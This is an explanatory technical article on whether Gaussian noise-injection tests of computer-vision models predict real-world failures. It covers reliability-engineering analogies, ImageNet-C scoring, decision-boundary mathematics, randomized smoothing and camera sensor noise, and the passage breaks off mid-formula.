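# Does testing perception models with synthetic noise predict how they fail in the real world?

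## What is noise-injection testing, and where does it come from?

Noise-injection testing measures how well a computer vision or tracking system works with poor input. An engineer takes recordings with known correct answers, adds increasing amounts of artificial noise, and records how far the system's performance falls. Anyone can run the test easily and repeat it exactly, because a few lines of software produce the noise. Engineers sometimes also use the result to predict that a system that performs well under added noise will perform well in fog, in glare or behind a dirty lens. That prediction needs separate evidence, because the test measures only performance under artificial noise.

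The systems under test are perception models, which turn sensor data into descriptions of a scene, such as class labels, object boxes, pixel labels or tracks. For example, a pedestrian detector in a car draws a rectangle around every person it finds in a camera image. To test it, an engineer might collect 1,000 street images on which annotators have drawn the correct rectangles, and measure the share of pedestrians that the detector finds. The engineer then adds noise to the same images and measures that share again.

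If $x$ is an image, written as a list of pixel values, the noisy version is

$$x_\sigma = x + \sigma z,$$

where a random number generator draws every entry of $z$ independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is Gaussian noise, and $\sigma$ sets its typical size. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), $\sigma = 5$ gives a faint grain and $\sigma = 50$ a heavy one. The engineer repeats the count at several values of $\sigma$ and plots performance against them. Suppose the detector finds 92% of pedestrians with no noise, 90% at $\sigma = 10$, 81% at $\sigma = 20$ and 45% at $\sigma = 40$. The plot of these four (invented) numbers is a degradation curve, and $\sigma$ is its severity, the setting that controls how strong the added noise is.

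The images, correct answers and detector stay the same as $\sigma$ changes, so any fall in the score comes from the noise. Recordings from clear and foggy days also differ in their streets and people, so a lower score on the foggy days might not come from the fog.

Noise is one kind of perturbation, which here means any change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. A synthetic corruption is a perturbation that software computes and applies to an existing image or recording. A real-world perturbation arises in the scene, the optics or the sensor, before or during recording. Researchers often blur the two. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) treats "natural perturbations" and "common corruptions" as names for the same thing, and gives Gaussian noise in low light as an example. Both kinds produce a distribution shift, a difference between the data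 a model was trained on and the data it is used on, but not necessarily the same one.

Noise also has a long history in training, separate from its use in testing. Akbiyik (2023) describes adding noise as one of the oldest ways to enlarge a neural network's training data, and notes that a badly chosen variance can harm the result. A model trained with Gaussian noise has already encountered the kind of noise used in the test, so its degradation curve must be interpreted differently from that of a model trained on clean images.

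### Why the noise is usually Gaussian

The normal distribution is used for both physical and practical reasons. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many small independent effects approaches a normal distribution when none of them dominates. Some of the random error in a sensor arises in roughly this way, although camera noise also has parts that depend on the brightness of the scene. The normal distribution is also convenient because, with the mean at zero, a single number, $\sigma$, describes the noise completely, so the test has only one parameter to vary.

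Gaussian noise is also unusually easy to work with mathematically. Two independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ add up to a Gaussian error with standard deviation $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$. Any linear operation on Gaussian noise, such as a blur filter, produces Gaussian noise. An engineer can therefore often calculate by hand how noise passes through a simple system. However, these conveniences are not evidence that fog or dirt resembles Gaussian noise.

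Perturbations can differ from independent Gaussian noise in two ways that matter for testing. A structured perturbation has values that are related across pixels, over time or to the content of the scene. For example, a speck of dirt on the lens darkens the same patch of pixels from frame to frame, and fog hides distant objects more than near ones. A heavy-tailed perturbation produces extreme values far more often than a normal distribution with the same variance.

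The second difference can be large. Under a normal distribution, a value more than five standard deviations from the mean occurs about once in 1.7 million draws. Suppose instead that 99% of values come from a narrow normal distribution (standard deviation 0.72) and 1% come from a wide one (standard deviation 7), both centered on zero. This mixture has the same standard deviation as the standard normal distribution, 1, but a value beyond five occurs about once in 210 draws. An engineer who chose normal noise by matching only the sensor's measured variance would miss almost all of the large errors.

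Haralick's 1992 paper *Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* divided random error into a small component that affects all of the data and a large component that affects only a small fraction. He considered additive Gaussian noise a reasonable model of the small component. For the large one he proposed "replacement noise", which swaps a correct value for an unrelated one, as happens when one object hides part of another. He warned that algorithms that work almost perfectly under small errors everywhere often fail under a few large ones. A test with Gaussian noise alone cannot check this claim. He was writing about the hand-built algorithms of the time and gave no measurements to support the warning, so it rests on his experience as an engineer.

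### The root in sensor engineering

Radio engineers had long used known noise to measure their equipment. An amplifier adds noise of its own to whatever it amplifies, and a single reading at the output cannot separate the two. In the Y-factor method, as Keysight's *Noise Figure Measurement Accuracy* describes it, a calibrated noise source feeds the input of the device and an analyser measures the noise that comes out. The output power is

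$$P = G k B\,(T_{\text{source}} + T_{\text{amp}}),$$

where $G$ is the gain, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, $B$ is the bandwidth, and the two temperatures express the noise of the source and of the amplifier. The engineer measures $P$ at a hot and a cold setting of the source and takes the ratio $Y = P_{\text{hot}}/P_{\text{cold}}$. Gain and bandwidth cancel, which leaves

$$T_{\text{amp}} = \frac{T_{\text{hot}} - Y\,T_{\text{cold}}}{Y - 1}.$$

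With source temperatures of 1,000 and 290 kelvin and a ratio of 3, the amplifier's own noise temperature is (1,000 − 870)/2, or 65 kelvin.

Vision scientists have applied the same idea to people. Pelli and Farell (1998), in *Why Use Noise?*, recommend measuring the faintest pattern an observer can detect, first on a plain display and then on one with added noise. Comparing the two thresholds separates the observer's ability at the task from the noise inside their visual system. Baldwin, Baker and Hess (2016), in *What Do Contrast Threshold Equivalent Noise Studies Actually Measure?*, explain that the method assumes a linear system, one whose output is proportional to its input. An amplifier in its working range is close to linear, so two measurements are enough to determine its output for any input in that range. A neural network is far from linear, so measuring its response to one kind of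 input disturbance, however carefully, does not determine its response to another.

Haralick brought this practice of measurement into computer vision as a general protocol. He complained that researchers published algorithms after showing only that a task was possible, so the engineers who had to build working systems had no performance figures. His protocol starts with a model of ideal images, on which a sound algorithm should make no mistakes. It adds a random perturbation model, which specifies how imperfect images arise from ideal ones, and a criterion that measures the difference between the ideal and actual outputs. The result is the expected error as a function of the perturbation's parameters and the algorithm's settings.

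A modern degradation curve covers only a small part of that design. Besides noise, Haralick wanted to vary object contrast, occlusion and background clutter, and he wanted the test images to cover the permissible range of lighting, size and orientation. He also wanted to know how errors pass from one processing stage to the next. *Random Perturbation Models and Performance Characterization in Computer Vision* works this out for a sequence of edge finding, edge linking and gap filling. It starts from a noise model for the input image and derives the probabilities of missed features, false alarms and wrong groupings in later stages. Testers can rarely derive such results for modern perception models, so they have to measure them.

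### The root in reliability engineering

Reliability engineers face a different problem because good equipment seldom fails while they are observing it. One of their solutions is fault injection, which Kooli and Di Natale define as inserting faults into a system and monitoring its responses. In the 1970s this meant shorting connections on a circuit board to see what the computer did. *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools*, a 1997 review by Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer, describes a typical set-up with an injector that introduces the faults, a workload generator that gives the machine ordinary tasks, and a monitor that records the consequences. In a noise test, the test images correspond closely to the workload, the noise generator to the injector, and the scoring program to the monitor.

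The experiments in that review suggest that one kind of injected error cannot stand in for another. Engineers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden disturbed a processor with heavy-ion radiation and with variations in its power supply. Radiation caused mostly errors on the address bus, the lines that select a memory location, while power disturbances affected mostly the control signals. On a fault-tolerant computer in Vienna, researchers compared radiation, electromagnetic interference and faults forced directly onto the chip's pins. Pin faults were better at exercising error detection outside the processor and the other two were better for detection in software, so a team using only one method would have left some safeguards nearly untested.

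Hsueh and her co-authors also point out that fault injection covers only the faults the engineer chose to emulate and cannot provide the mean time between failures. A degradation curve has the same limitation. If $A(s)$ is performance at severity $s$ and $p(s)$ is the share of operating time the system spends at that severity, then average performance in use is $\int A(s)\,p(s)\,ds$. The curve gives $A$, but $p$ can be found only by observing the real operating environment. The formula also makes sense only if real conditions correspond to values of $s$.

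The other answer is accelerated life testing, in which engineers raise the stress on a product to make it fail sooner. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that this helps because a test in which five of ten units fail gives more information than one in which two of 1,000 fail. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to roughly 10 months. The ratio of life in use to life under test, here 14, is called the acceleration factor.

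The calculation is valid only if high stress produces the same failures as normal use, but sooner. NIST calls this "true acceleration". Each failure mechanism has its own acceleration factor. In NIST's example, a rise from 25°C to 125°C speeds up a chemical process by a factor of 133 if its activation energy (the energy barrier the reaction must cross) is 0.5 electronvolts, and by a factor of 17,597 if it is 1.0.

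A part might have both weaknesses. In normal use, the low-energy mechanism would destroy it after 10 years and the high-energy one after 200. At 125°C, the low-energy mechanism needs about 660 hours and the high-energy one about 100. Every part in the oven therefore fails from the high-energy mechanism, which customers would never see, and an engineer who redesigned the part to pass this test might leave the low-energy weakness in place.

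Escobar and Meeker describe such a mistake in a test of light-emitting diodes. The most severe setting, 130°C and 40 milliamperes, caused a new failure mode. When engineers first included the data from that setting, they got physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so the analysts had to leave those data out. The same review describes a costly effort to remove a failure that would never have occurred outside the test. Its guidelines therefore require that an accelerated test produce the failure mode seen in the field, and that the stress correspond to the variables that cause actual failures.

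This condition also applies to noise injection, which usually meets it less well than oven testing does. An oven exposes a part to more of the heat it will meet in service. Gaussian noise may be a reasonable exaggeration of a dim scene, where sensor noise is strong relative to the light. Fog and a dirty lens stress a model differently, so Gaussian noise is only a proxy for them, meaning an easier test used in place of the real condition. A proxy can still predict failures in the real condition, but testers need evidence that it does.

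Reliability engineers can assume less when they only want to find a product's weak points. In a highly accelerated life test, or HALT, they push a product until it breaks, study the cause, and decide whether that failure could occur in use. *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* reports wide agreement that this qualitative use can help. To claim that such a test demonstrates a certain level of reliability, engineers must assume that they have identified one dominant failure mechanism and that the chosen stress accelerates it.

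### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

A single dial for Gaussian noise leaves out most of what cameras encounter. The best-known attempt to widen the test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built from the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of synthetic corruption:

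- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type of corruption comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of the test set. Software generates all of them, including weather effects such as fog, which differs for every image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, so that the benchmark measures how a model performs on changes that were not in its training data.

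Some corruptions are harder than others, so the scoring divides by the errors of a reference model, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For a model $f$ and a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}},$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images that a model misclassifies at severity $s$. The average of the 15 corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction. Take some invented error rates for fog, in percent:

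| Model | Clean images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Sum of levels 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 44 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 350 |
| Newer model | 24 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 65 | 80 | 265 |

The newer model's corruption error for fog is 265/350, or about 76%, but it was also much better on clean images. A second score, the relative corruption error, subtracts each model's clean error at every level before dividing. This gives 265 − 5 × 24 = 145 for the newer model and 350 − 5 × 44 = 130 for AlexNet, a ratio of about 112%. The newer model therefore makes fewer mistakes in fog than AlexNet, but fog reduces its accuracy more.

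Hendrycks and Dietterich found a similar pattern in the classifiers of that period. ResNet-50, a network design from 2015, had an mCE of 76.7% and a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's clean error of 43.5%. Most of the gain reflected better overall accuracy, and they reported negligible change in relative robustness between the two generations. That result averages all 15 corruptions and describes networks that are now old.

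The average can also hide differences between corruptions. In their results, VGG-19 with batch normalisation, another classifier, has a better mCE than ResNet-18 (81.6% against 84.7%) and does better on Gaussian noise (82% against 87%). On pixelated images, however, ResNet-18 does better, at 80% against 85%. Gaussian noise supplies one fifteenth of the mCE score, so a finding about one does not automatically extend to the other.

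Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by an approximation of how often each one occurs in the real world. The mCE instead weights all corruptions equally, so frosted glass counts as much as motion blur, although few cars or cameras encounter the two equally often. Hendrycks and Dietterich expected progress on the benchmark to indicate general gains in robustness because the corruptions are numerous and varied. This is reasonable, but the benchmark's design alone cannot confirm it. In an earlier version of the work, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) also reported that scores on corrupted images of 32 × 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones.

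Some newer tools have testers start with the operating conditions and then choose corruptions to simulate them. NRTK's *Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, documentation for a software toolkit, lists risks such as environmental conditions and sensor limitations, along with functions that simulate them. This makes clear which real-world risk each test is meant to represent, though the simulated risk still has to be compared with the real one.

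### Three things a curve might predict

"Predicts real-world failure" can mean several things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. Escobar and Meeker list several purposes of accelerated tests, including assessing reliability, comparing manufacturers, and detecting failure modes so that engineers can correct them. Each of these purposes has a counterpart in noise testing.

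**The size of the real-world drop.** Suppose detector A finds 92% of pedestrians in clear weather and 70% in a certain fog, and its degradation curve also passes through 70% at $\sigma = 25$. Any continuous curve that starts above 70% and ends below it must cross 70% somewhere, so this match alone is not evidence that noise at $\sigma = 25$ predicts the effect of the fog. Testing that requires a second detector that was not used to choose $\sigma$. If detector B finds 80% of pedestrians at $\sigma = 25$, it should find about 80% in the fog. A safety engineer needs this kind of prediction to state how often a system will miss a person. Of the three kinds, it requires the most numerical precision.

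**The order of competing models.** If B finds 74% in the fog, the forecast was six points too high, but its ranking of the two detectors was still right. That may be all someone choosing between two products needs. The ranking can also be right simply because a model that is better on clean images is often better on everything, in which case an ordinary accuracy test would have given the same ranking. Researchers try to remove this effect by measuring effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy under a distribution shift exceeds what its accuracy on ordinary test data would predict.

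**The kind of failure.** A detector can miss a person who is there or report one who is not, and it can fail on distant people or on near ones. It may miss the same share of pedestrians in two tests but miss entirely different pedestrians in each. Heavy noise might make it miss small, distant figures scattered across many images. A speck of dirt on the lens might hide one nearby person for two continuous seconds, which matters far more to a braking system. A team that wants to repair a model most needs to know the kind of failure. In accelerated life testing, the kind of failure is considered before the amount, because unrecognised failures of the wrong kind can make the estimated lifetime seriously wrong.

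## What does a degradation curve under Gaussian noise measure?

For a simple enough model, an engineer can calculate the degradation curve by hand. The curve depends on one number per image, the distance from the image to the nearest input that the model gets wrong. Researchers found that neural networks of the 2010s behaved roughly the same way. An engineer can use the same calculation to find perturbations whose effects the curve predicts poorly, including some that look much milder than the noise.

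### The linear case

Suppose a model multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and answers "pedestrian" if the total is positive. The total is $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the list of weights and $x$ is the list of pixel values. Dividing $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number doesn't change any answer, so we can assume that $w$ has length 1.

An image with $n$ pixel values is a point in a space with $n$ axes. The points where the total is zero form a plane called the decision boundary. For an image of a pedestrian that the model classifies correctly, the total is a positive number $d$, which is also the image's distance from the plane. Every point on the far side of the plane is an error, so errors fill half of the space.

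Adding Gaussian noise $\sigma z$ to the image changes the total from $d$ to

$$d + \sigma\,w^\top z.$$

The term $w^\top z$ is a weighted sum of independent standard normal values, so it is normal too, with mean 0 and variance $\sum_i w_i^2 = 1$. The model makes a mistake when this single random value falls below $-d/\sigma$, which gives

$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

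where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$.

The formula can also be used to calculate the distance to the boundary from a measured error rate. Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies of an image at $\sigma = 0.1$, with pixel values now running from 0 to 1 (on the 0–255 scale, this $\sigma$ is about 25). One percent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.326 standard deviations below the mean, so the boundary is 0.2326 away from the image. The formula then predicts the rest of the curve from that one measurement, including error rates of 12% at $\sigma = 0.2$ and about one in 600,000 at $\sigma = 0.05$. If the engineer measures quite different rates, the boundary near that image is not flat.

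The curve for a whole test set averages the curves for its individual images, so a single point on it can be misleading. Suppose half of the images lie 0.1 from the boundary and half lie 0.5 from it. At $\sigma = 0.1$ the average error is 7.9%, the same as if every image lay 0.141 away. At $\sigma = 0.3$ the error is 21% for the mixed set, but it would be 32% if every image lay 0.141 away. Engineers therefore need to test at several noise levels to learn how the distances are distributed.

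The distance $d$ to the nearest error is small compared with the distance the noise typically moves an image. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, worked this out for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values each. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical noisy copy lies $0.1\sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, from the original. If a linear model misclassifies 1% of those copies, its nearest error is only 0.23 from the original, about 24 times closer. If each image had only three values, a typical noisy copy would lie 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

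Noise has to be so long because it is spread evenly over 3,072 perpendicular directions and the model responds to only one of them. A change aimed straight at the boundary, called an adversarial perturbation, needs a length of only 0.23 to have the same effect as noise of length 5.54 on an unlucky draw. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had already distinguished robustness to random noise from robustness to aimed changes, for linear and quadratic classifiers.

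### How closely neural networks followed the formula

A neural network's decision boundary is not a plane, so the formula has to be tested on it by experiment. Ford and colleagues did this for image classifiers from 2019 and earlier, using only Gaussian noise. For each test image, they found the $\sigma$ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent, which alters the image in small steps towards a wrong answer. Most images lay close to the line the formula predicts. The largest departures came from a network trained on adversarial perturbations, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

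The agreement is looser for single images. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted the nearest "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong answer found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. For a CIFAR-10 image, the predicted distance was 0.081 and the search found an error at 0.159. (The printed error rate for that image, 0.21%, gives a distance of 0.115, while 0.081 corresponds to 2.1%, so one of the figures is probably a slip.) Ford and colleagues also describe an exception, a classifier of handwritten digits that adversarial training had made more robust to small aimed changes but no more accurate in noise.

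One of their results needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. If a model's error rate $\mu$ under Gaussian noise is below one half, then at least half of the *noisy* images lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which limits how far typical samples from a Gaussian can be from a set of a given probability. A flat boundary keeps errors as far from the noisy images as the theorem allows, and the five networks in the experiment were close to that limit. The theorem does not determine the distance from the clean image to an error.

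Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, picked $m$ random directions out of $n$ and searched for the smallest change, using only those directions, that changed the classifier's output. If the decision boundary is flat, this change should be about $\sqrt{n/m}$ times as long as the smallest change with no restriction on direction. For LeNet, VGG-F and VGG-19, the average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10, even when $m$ was only 1% of $n$.

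Ordinary noise corresponds to a single random direction, $m = 1$, where their proof needs a much stricter assumption. The curvature of the boundary, multiplied by the distance to it, must be at most $0.2\,m/n$, which is roughly one part in a million for $m = 1$ and about 150,000 values per image. Their two-dimensional plots of the boundary supported the assumption only down to about $m = n/1000$. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that cross-sections of the boundary range from nearly flat to highly curved, depending on the directions chosen. It also reports that the boundary is usually far away in random directions and close in a few.

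Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied the link under tighter control. They trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves, for which software can determine every correct answer. The network classified 98.75% of test images correctly, but changes of length 0.15 aimed at causing errors cut this to 12.86%. Adding Gaussian noise during training made these attacks over 90% less effective. The noise therefore moved the boundary away from the images, as the formula suggests, although drawings of curves are much simpler than street scenes.

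These experiments are old and do not establish that a current perception model follows the formula. A tester can check a particular model by measuring its error on one image at several values of $\sigma$ and calculating $d$ from each measurement. If the boundary is nearly flat, the values of $d$ will agree.

### When the noise has structure

The formula uses only the size of the noise along $w$. Independent noise has the same size in every direction, so its variance per pixel determines the error rate. Structured noise can be small in most directions and large in a few.

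Suppose every pixel still has a noise variance of 0.01, but 1% of that variance comes from a brightness change that all 3,072 values share. The noise in pixel $i$ is then

$$\sqrt{0.0099}\;z_i + 0.01\,s,$$

where $s$ is one standard normal value for the whole image. The shared part has a standard deviation of 0.01, about 2.5 grey levels out of 255, and a viewer would hardly notice it beneath noise ten times as strong.

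If a linear model weights all values equally, each weight is $1/\sqrt{3072}$. The independent parts of the noise largely cancel and contribute a variance of 0.0099, while the shared parts add up and contribute $0.0001 \times 3072 = 0.3072$. The standard deviation along $w$ is then $\sqrt{0.3171} = 0.563$ instead of 0.1. At $d = 0.2326$, the error rate rises from 1% to $\Phi(-0.413)$, or about 34%.

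For a model whose weights add up to zero, the brightness change cancels completely. The standard deviation along $w$ is $\sqrt{0.0099}$ and the error rate stays near 1%. Most models would fall between these extremes:

| Share of the squared weights in the brightness direction | Error under independent noise | Error with the shared brightness change |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 0.97% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
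| 10% | 1.0% | 12% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 34% |

All four models have the same degradation curve under Gaussian noise, so no amount of testing with such noise could tell them apart.

In general, if $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, which records the variance of each pixel and how pixels vary together, then the variance along $w$ is $w^\top \Sigma w$ and

$$\text{error rate} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right).$$

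*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proved bounds based on the same quantity and extended them to curved boundaries that are nearly flat close to the image. If $w$ points in a random direction, $w^\top \Sigma w$ is on average the variance per pixel, and the noise's structure makes little difference. A trained model's direction depends on what helped to classify the training images, so it is not random.

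Franceschi and colleagues added noise only to the nearly white pixels of 30,000 ImageNet photographs and measured how much VGG-19 could tolerate. The results roughly matched the theory for random directions, but the network sometimes tolerated more noise than the theory allowed on images with many white pixels. They suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so their position is related to the direction of the decision boundary. Structured noise can therefore be either less or more harmful than random noise.

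A change in brightness is often a mild perturbation for trained networks, so the 34% above is not a forecast for them. In tests by Ford and colleagues, Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier trained without added noise, had an average accuracy of 68.6% over the five brightness levels of ImageNet-C and 40.3% over the five levels of Gaussian noise. This comparison shows that a model with equal weights describes a photograph classifier poorly, but it does not measure $w$, because the levels of the two corruptions are not matched in size. Testers can find the directions to which a real model is sensitive only by trying them.

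In the same tests, a small amount of structure in the noise sharply reduced a model's accuracy. Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 with Gaussian noise and tested it on the strongest Gaussian noise in the benchmark. It classified 57% of the images correctly when the software added the noise directly in memory, but only 10% on the publicly released copies of the noisy images, which were JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but compression alters noise in a way that depends on neighbouring pixels.

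Noise training also had opposite effects on different synthetic corruptions. It raised the network's average accuracy under Gaussian noise from 40.3% to 67.5%, but lowered it from 60.0% to 54.0% in synthetic fog and from 45.2% to 39.0% under reduced contrast. Researchers have since studied this pattern by separating corruptions into fine and coarse detail.

### When a few scenes are much worse than the rest

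Heavy tails have little effect on the error if the extreme values occur independently in single pixels and $w$ spreads its weight evenly over many values, because the extremes average out. In the earlier mixture, 1% of values come from a distribution about ten times as wide as the rest. If this mixture is scaled to a standard deviation of 0.1 and $w$ covers 3,072 values evenly, the weighted sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and the error at $d = 0.2326$ remains about 1%.

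Franceschi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for several kinds of random noise, including one they use to model salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Their estimate fitted VGG-19 well on 200 ImageNet images. This was a weak test of heavy-tailed noise, though. With so many pixels, each value in their sparse noise approximately follows a Laplace distribution, whose extremes are far less severe than those of real salt-and-pepper noise.

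Averaging over pixels does not help when the severity changes from one scene to the next, because every pixel in a bad scene is noisy at once. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.05 in 99% of scenes and 0.8675 in the remaining 1%. The average variance is

$$0.99 \times 0.05^2 + 0.01 \times 0.8675^2 = 0.0100,$$

the same as for constant noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. The average error rate is

$$0.99\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{0.05}\right) + 0.01\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{0.8675}\right),$$

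which gives the following results for a linear model (ignoring the limits at black and white, which real images cannot exceed):

| Distance to the boundary, $d$ | Error with $\sigma = 0.1$ in every scene | Error with $\sigma$ varying by scene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2326 | 1.00% | 0.39% |
| 0.267 | 0.38% | 0.38% |
| 0.5 | 0.00003% | 0.28% |

Varying severity therefore causes fewer errors than constant noise for images close to the boundary and far more for distant ones. The bad scenes are only 1% of all scenes but account for three quarters of the average variance. The other 99% have so little noise that an image at a distance of 0.2326 is more than four standard deviations from an error. Even in the bad scenes, the noise pushes the image towards the boundary only half of the time, so the average error rate cannot rise much above 0.5%.

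At $d = 0.5$, constant noise causes a mistake only if it deviates by at least five standard deviations, whereas 0.58 standard deviations are enough in a bad scene. The average error is then about 10,000 times what the constant-noise calculation predicts. This underestimate matters most for models that do well in noise tests, because they keep most images far from their boundaries.

The degradation curve gives the correct average here when its values at 0.05 and 0.8675 are weighted by how often each severity occurs. Reading it instead at the single $\sigma$ that matches the average variance is a mistake. The test must also cover the rare, severe settings. Even the correct average does not show that the errors cluster in bad scenes. At $d = 0.5$, the model fails on 28% of images from a bad scene and almost none from the others. This clustering is a particular problem for a tracker that has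 to follow an object from frame to frame.

### From a noise test to a guarantee

Randomized smoothing turns performance under Gaussian noise into a mathematical guarantee. The method builds a new classifier $g$ from an existing one, $f$. To classify an image, $g$ applies $f$ to many copies with different Gaussian noise and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if $f$ gives the top answer with probability at least $p_A$ and any other answer with probability at most $p_B$, then $g$ keeps its answer under every change to the image shorter than

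$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With two classes this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which is the half-space formula again. The proof asks which model, among all those that give the top answer with probability $p_A$ around the original image, would suffer most from a change $\delta$. The worst one has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. After the change, it still gives the top answer with probability

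$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right),$$

which is above one half as long as $\delta$ is shorter than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Since no model can do worse, the guarantee holds for any $f$, however curved its boundary. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the radius is 1.16.

The guarantee covers $g$, not the original classifier $f$. It ensures only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can have a large certified radius. Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certificate holds with high probability rather than certainty. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image for an error probability of at most 0.1%, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certified radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$. The computation required remains a limitation. *LipNeXt*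 (2026) puts it at thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image.

On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could certify that the answer would stay correct under any change to the image shorter than 0.5 for 49% of images, shorter than 1.0 for 37%, and shorter than 3.0 for 12%. A change of length 1.0 could alter 100 pixel values by about 25 grey levels each, or 1,000 by about 8.

That allowance is very small for each value when it is spread over a whole photograph. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so raising each by one grey level out of 255 is a change of length $\sqrt{150{,}528}/255 = 1.52$. This exceeds a radius of 1.0, and a radius of 3.0 permits a uniform change of less than two grey levels. Fog that altered every value by 0.1 on the 0–1 scale would be a change of length 39.

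The noise used for smoothing is longer still, about 194 at $\sigma = 0.5$, but it is spread over 150,528 directions, with a typical size of only 0.5 in each. The fog's whole length of 39 is in one direction. A model can therefore handle noise that looks much worse than fog and still have no guarantee in fog, though it will not necessarily fail there. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change longer than $R$, some classifier with the same probabilities under noise would give a different answer, so the noise test alone cannot show whether the model will fail in fog.

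Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, measured the average certified radius of smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers under synthetic corruptions, counting wrong answers as zero. The average fell by up to 54% between clean images and the highest severity for a group of five corruptions (brightness, fog, frost, snow and contrast). It fell much less for a group containing Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, pixelation and JPEG compression. Networks trained for robustness without smoothing kept a high accuracy on the same weather images, so the images were not simply too hard to recognise. These results are averages over groups of synthetic corruptions on models from 2021 or earlier, and do not show how smoothed models perform in real fog.

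Researchers can also build certificates for other kinds of change, but they must describe the change mathematically. A certificate for fog, for example, would be only as good as the mathematical description of fog. *GSmooth* (2022) builds certificates for transformations such as zoom blur. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) instead trains a model of the corruptions and applies smoothing within it, which gave 92.5% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images in one setting. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that handle both images and text, but still limits its guarantees to bounded pixel changes and geometric changes such as rotation.

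## How do real perturbations differ from injected Gaussian noise?

Gaussian noise has the same strength at every pixel, and its value at one pixel is unrelated to the neighbouring pixels, the previous frame or the scene. Some camera noise nearly fits this description when it first arises, but processing inside the camera then changes it. Fog, glare and dirt do not fit the description at all.

### Noise from light and electronics

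Photons hitting a camera sensor free electrons in each pixel during the exposure, and the electronics convert the collected charge into a number. Photons arrive at random, so even a perfect sensor pointed at an unchanging wall would record a slightly different number each time. The electron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average therefore varies by about 10 between exposures, and one that collects 10,000 varies by about 100.

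The electronics add read noise, which is present even in complete darkness, and rounding to a whole number adds a small error. EMVA (2021), the European Machine Vision Association, adds up these three sources in EMVA 1288, its standard for measuring cameras. Slightly rearranged, its formula for the variance of a pixel value is

$$\sigma_y^2 = K^2\left(\mu_e + \sigma_d^2\right) + \frac{1}{12},$$

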